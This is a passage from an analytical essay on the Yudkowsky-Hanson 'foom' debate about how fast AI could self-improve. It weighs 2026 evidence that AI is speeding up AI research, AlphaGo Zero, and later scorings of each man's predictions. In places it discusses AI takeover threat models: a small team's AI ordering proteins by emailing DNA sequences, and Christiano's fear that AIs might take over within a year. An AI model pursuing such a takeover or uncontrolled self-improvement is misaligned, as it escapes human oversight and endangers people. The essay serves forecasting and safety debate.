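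In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI progress has not simply jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate, because the scores of unreleased models keep rising along the steeper line. The public models alone could fit either pattern. The difference matters for Yudkowsky's argument because stronger feedback would produce a lasting change of slope, whereas a single jump could be a windfall.

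Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In April 2026 the company said that it was well short of a doubling, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that the company considered its research significantly faster but still not twice as fast. By early November Anthropic was calling the threshold imminent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

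METR thought Anthropic had been slow to recognize the signs. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already passed the doubling too. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used it to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power still grows at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a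 range of two to three times.

New methods in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments have not increased any faster than before, developing methods two to three times as fast requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each researcher would have to work ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would not be enough, because they would get in each other's way.

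Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speedup, which closely matches the result of Cotra's calculation, but the uncertainty in that calculation compounds with each step. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold, and methods and computing had contributed equally, methods would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour would need to speed up a little over threefold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

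The doubling also bears on the dispute over computing power. One of Whitfill and Wu's two results implied that more research labour would achieve almost nothing without more full-size experiments. If AI labour caused most of a doubling, it is hard to believe that this result applies to Anthropic in 2026, unless AI has helped mainly by making experiments cheaper. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, among other parts.

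### Between the permitted and excluded paths

Until about 2025, AI development looked much like the smooth path that Yudkowsky had allowed was possible. Programmers steadily improved systems they only partly understood, and those systems contributed little to AI theory. He had said that such a path would count against his view to some degree.

The following year fits none of Yudkowsky's paths well. The smooth path he ruled out assumed an AI that mostly did not modify itself. Claude now contributes to most of the work of building its successors, so people no longer supply all the effort. But Claude helps people train another model, whereas Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would make itself smarter by rewriting its own mind. In Burtsev's terms, each round of feedback has to wait for a new generation, which limits how fast the gains can multiply.

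It is also unclear where these systems belong on Yudkowsky's scale from stupidity to genius. They can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but Anthropic still judged Claude to be well behind skilled people at choosing goals. Judged by the proofs, AI has passed very smart humans at a pace that people could follow, which Yudkowsky said should not happen. A defender could answer that research judgement is the ability that sets off a foom, and that AI has not reached human level at it. This defence is reasonable, since he did tie the threshold to AI theory, but it will be much harder to make if Claude comes to lead most of Anthropic's research and progress is still only a few times faster than before.

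The growth rate doesn't decide the matter either. Yudkowsky's two to six orders of magnitude, over his upper limit of two years, require a doubling at least every sixteen weeks. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, or seventeen weeks. But the time horizon measures the length of tasks, not the power of a mind, so the closeness of the two numbers means little by itself. The comparison does show how slow a foom his two-year limit would allow.

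Cotra and Mowshowitz both think a naive extrapolation of the recent acceleration leads to an explosion within about a year. The forecast depends on each gain in research speed producing another at least as large, and one year in which the pace roughly doubled is not enough evidence that this will happen. If the feedback became self-sustaining in mid-2026, Yudkowsky's two-year limit would not end until mid-2028.

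## How the two men later judged their own predictions

Yudkowsky and Hanson kept returning to their dispute after 2008, and Yudkowsky came to think that events had supported his side. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when new facts come in, but revising the criterion for success or failure needs closer scrutiny because it can make a failed prediction count as correct.

### The debate at Jane Street

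In June 2011 the two men debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street, and they later reprinted the transcript. Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. This is easier to check than most of what they wrote in 2008, because it involves a quantity that can be compared with past cases. Hanson gave a rough benchmark, saying that farming spread about equally through the first farmers taking over territory and through other people copying them. By that standard, an AI project would have to end up with much more than half of the new economy for Yudkowsky's claim to hold.

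Before the debate, 45 people in the audience agreed with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards the counts were 32 and 33, so Hanson won by losing fewer supporters. He wrote that the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

Yudkowsky also estimated how many insights AI still lacked. He guessed that it needed about ten more the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure that it needed more than one and fewer than a thousand, and he thought a hundred unlikely. This made his criterion more exact than in 2008, when he had said only that architecture was mostly deep insights. But he did not say what the ten would be, so people can still dispute whether the transformer, for example, was one of them.

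Yudkowsky imagined a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement". The team would build a one-of-a-kind prototype from published ideas and a few of its own. Its AI would absorb what it needed from the internet, work out how proteins fold, and email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. He thought AI projects of the time resembled species, which share genes only among their own members. Hanson answered, as he had in 2008, that designs would start to fit together once an industry formed.

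In 2011, Hanson described one way a local takeoff could happen. A brain emulation that is 90% right is useless, so the first team to get everything right would suddenly have a working mind. If computers were already cheap by then, the team could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive when the other technologies were ready. In 2008, he had found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead". He kept that forecast in 2011 but gave this scenario as an exception.

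An audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world. Hanson had no doubt that it could, and thought that something the size of a cell phone probably could too. But he doubted that one team could reach such power alone.

### Hanson restates his case

A few days later Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. In December 2008 he had called locality "the real sticking point". The two issues are connected, since a powerful enough insight could put one team far ahead. But a researcher would test locality by comparing the leading projects, and chunkiness by measuring how much each new idea adds.

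Yudkowsky's best example of a powerful architectural change was the step from apes to humans. At Jane Street he had mentioned Kanzi, an ape who grew up among researchers and picked up much of what they were trying to teach his mother, but never became a scientist. Hanson replied that many people could not work at the top levels of human society either, and that nobody had reason to think their brains lacked some special design. He thought humans had pulled ahead because language let them accumulate what they learned. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, and once humans had enough, other apes couldn't copy them. This explains how a species could get far ahead without many new insights into thinking, but it also means that a small change in ability can have enormous effects, which is close to what worried Yudkowsky.

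In 2011 Hanson also predicted that future superintelligences would get their abilities "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". In his 2008 posts he had mostly stressed content. The addition of computing power turned out to be one of his best predictions.

Hanson became less optimistic about Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts. In 2008 he had praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". By 2011 he admitted that it still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or else "the wrong content or format". He still believed that content generally matters most. Cyc's slow learning could hardly have changed that belief, because the failure of any large database could mean that it held too little content or the wrong kind.

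In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that people argued about AI by playing "reference class tennis", each insisting on a favourite comparison. He said Hanson's was with the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied in February 2013 that past jumps in growth gave only a "useful, if weak" starting point, and that he claimed no hidden law of history. He had already told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the pattern could well break, so he was restating his view. In 2014 he titled a post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "I Still Don't Get Foom".

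### AlphaGo Zero

The first large piece of new evidence came from the board game Go. When Google DeepMind's early Go programs succeeded, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that their success confirmed what he had said in the debate. Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software* that single firms often make sudden gains in single products. He compared a human-level AI to a nation, whose abilities cover a huge range and grow steadily because they come from many teams.

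Hanson also said he might change his mind if he saw a dataset of software projects and innovations in which some group of AI programs had unusually general abilities and came from unusually large single steps. A reader offered a small example from Arimaa, another board game. The winning program had gained about 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength over the previous year. A couple of changes had added 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many had added less, so the two largest supplied about 40% of the gain. That progress is fairly lumpy, but one narrow program isn't enough to tell whether progress in general AI will be too.

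AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts and had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero did both with a single network and learned only by playing against itself. A search looked ahead from each position and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. The network then learned to suggest those moves, which improved the next search. After three days, running on four of Google's specialised chips, AlphaGo Zero played better than any human.

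Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to keep AI from advancing quickly, but AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of Go theory. Hanson had also expected AI developers to need components from many other companies, but one laboratory had built a strong system from a few simple parts. Yudkowsky thought that if others couldn't do the same, they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

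Yudkowsky was struck by how quickly Go programs improved. Within two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers were losing interest. He wrote that this showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

This last argument changed Yudkowsky's criterion. In 2008 his main reason for expecting a foom was recursive self-improvement, as he acknowledged in 2017. AlphaGo Zero improved its play but never changed its learning method, so that method was a protected level in his sense of the term. He had also set narrow programs aside in 2008, when he wrote that Deep Blue beat people at chess "in an inhuman, specialized way". He did acknowledge that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

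Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said he had meant that broad abilities would need complicated combinations of such tools, in which the details would matter more than any single part, not that people had already found all the tools. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems were.

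He also narrowed an earlier claim in his reply. In 2011 he had written that new architecture deserved "only small credit for recent success" in AI. In 2017 he agreed that architecture could matter a lot in a specific, simple tool, but he still doubted that it could in broad systems.

AlphaGo Zero was modest evidence for Yudkowsky's position on whether AI needs human knowledge. It was weaker evidence on whether one laboratory could stay ahead, because Facebook released its own version of the same design, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018, less than seven months after DeepMind published the method. Go also suits self-play unusually well, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who has won. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that the real world is much harder to learn than Go, and asked anyone who now relied on that assumption to write it down so that later evidence could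 test it.

Large language models soon provided that evidence, and some of it supported each man. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reread Yudkowsky's post some years later and thought much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs. These systems can do many kinds of task with fairly short code, which counts against Hanson's 2017 reply. But they also contain billions of numbers learned from human writing. At Jane Street, Hanson had said that if a mind's architecture consisted of "a million little pieces", he would call it content. By that definition, the models do have the complexity he expected, but it is in the learned numbers instead of the code.

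### Yudkowsky's verdict in 2021

In late 2021 Yudkowsky held a series of written dialogues with other AI researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. He claimed that his views had held up better than Hanson's, and that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin ...". His main example was GPT-3, which he said Hanson's view did not allow for.

If one forecaster says 10, another says 20 and the answer is 40, the second was closer, but this argument requires both forecasts to be on record and on the same scale. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), searched the ebook for that argument and could not find it. 1a3orn did find the claim that an AI with human-like skill in one job could learn many others. That is a prediction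 of broad ability, but it doesn't imply that a simple design would be enough.

Yudkowsky's forecast changed most clearly on computing power. In December 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". In 2021 he thought it reasonable to expect more progress from enormous amounts of computing if powerful AI came soon. He attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science", so he changed his forecast but kept the theory behind it. The theory may be right, but nobody can easily test what cleverer researchers would have done. This explanation therefore protects his view from contrary evidence, much as "the wrong content or format" protected Hanson's.

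Yudkowsky also became more cautious about how capable an AI must be to foom. In 2008 he expected a foom by the time an AI could write its own AI theory textbooks. In one of the 2021 dialogues, he made a strong prediction only for AIs well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He was less and less sure about AIs further below that level, but warned that a foom could still happen before an AI reached it. An AI that matched leading AI researchers and still improved gradually would therefore contradict his 2008 prediction but not his strong 2021 one. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so this difference may soon matter.

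Other defenders of fast takeoff have stayed closer to the original condition. One wrote on LessWrong that nobody on that side had expected sudden progress before AI was good enough to do AI research, but admitted that the smooth progress so far had been mildly surprising.

Christiano, who expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky did, was unimpressed by Yudkowsky's record. He cited Yudkowsky's mistaken prediction that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and his picture of a small group building the first real AI. The leading systems have instead come from very large companies. The two also disagreed about whether AlphaGo should have surprised people who expected gradual progress. Yudkowsky remembered expert forecasters giving the program a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader found that two forecasting sites had put it at about 65% just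 before the match. But DeepMind had announced the program's first win over a professional that January, so the surprise may have come earlier.

By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. A gradual takeoff can also end in very fast growth, and his new timeline is not by itself evidence that one project will leave all the others behind, so his change of view does not necessarily mean Yudkowsky was right.

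### Hanson's forecast in 2023

Hanson summarised his view of AI risk again in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes him as expecting a roughly decade-long transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the world economy might double "every few months or faster".

| | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When growth speeds up | Around 2075 on one estimate, and about a century and a half away on another | Some time in the next few centuries |
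| How long the change takes | A few years | About a decade |
| Doubling time afterwards | A week to a month | A few months or less |

Hanson's later forecast is slower and vaguer in every row of the table. He kept the same criterion, a jump in the growth of the whole economy, and still reasoned from past trends. His new doubling time fits his historical figures slightly better than the old one did, since those figures implied three weeks to three months.

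The vaguer date makes Hanson's view harder to refute, because ordinary growth in the 2020s could not contradict a forecast that runs for centuries. Very fast growth before 2030 would come earlier than he expected, but if many firms shared in it, he would still have been right about the main point of the dispute.

### How outsiders scored the debate

1a3orn made the most careful outside attempt to score the two men's predictions. To avoid picking convenient quotations, 1a3orn used only the ebook, which covers 2008 to 2013, and mostly chose predictions that appear in it more than once. 1a3orn then compared how much later events would have surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky with how much they would have surprised someone who believed Hanson, which is an informal version of the likelihood ratio. The table states each claim as Yudkowsky would have put it.

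| Claim | 1a3orn's verdict | Doubts and objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc would not work | Yudkowsky | Cyc still has customers |
| AI would arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both men were very unsure of dates |
| AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned | Hanson | Developers mostly retrain models from scratch |
| Improvements to one AI would be hard to transfer to others | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant changes an AI makes to itself |
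| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Better algorithms might have worked on old computers |
| AI could do without most human knowledge | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | One commenter would have given it to Hanson outright |
| A few deep insights would be enough | Unclear | It depends on what counts as an insight |

1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

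The claim about computing power counted most in Hanson's favor. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power that developers used to train AI systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000-fold. A commenter replied with a thought experiment about sending modern chips or research papers back to 2008. The chips might have helped researchers discover modern methods, but the papers might have helped them more, because they could have started applying those methods at once on the machines they had. This is a reasonable point about the value of ideas, but it doesn't show that the guess about a desktop computer was right.

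The commenters argued longest about sharing, and some thought 1a3orn had drawn the opposite of the correct conclusion. Their disagreement depended on whether sharing has to happen between the AIs themselves or can go through the people who build them, which neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had specified in advance.

The table omits a clearer miss by Hanson. During the debate, he predicted that AIs able to read and use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc. Unlike most of the claims in the table, this one was about the order of events, so there is little room to dispute that it was wrong.

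The scoring also counts some evidence twice. Hanson won both claims about sharing for much the same reason, that developers converged on one kind of neural network. If those two wins count as one, the two men are tied at two wins each on the five claims that 1a3orn considered fairly clear. Which man ranks higher would then depend on how much weight the reader gives to computing power compared with Cyc.

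None of the seven claims tests what happens once AI does most AI research. One commenter therefore proposed postponing judgement on most of them, since Yudkowsky had always expected the world to look quite different by the time of an intelligence explosion. That is a fair reading of his 2008 posts, but it also means he could not yet count most results from before such an explosion in his favour.
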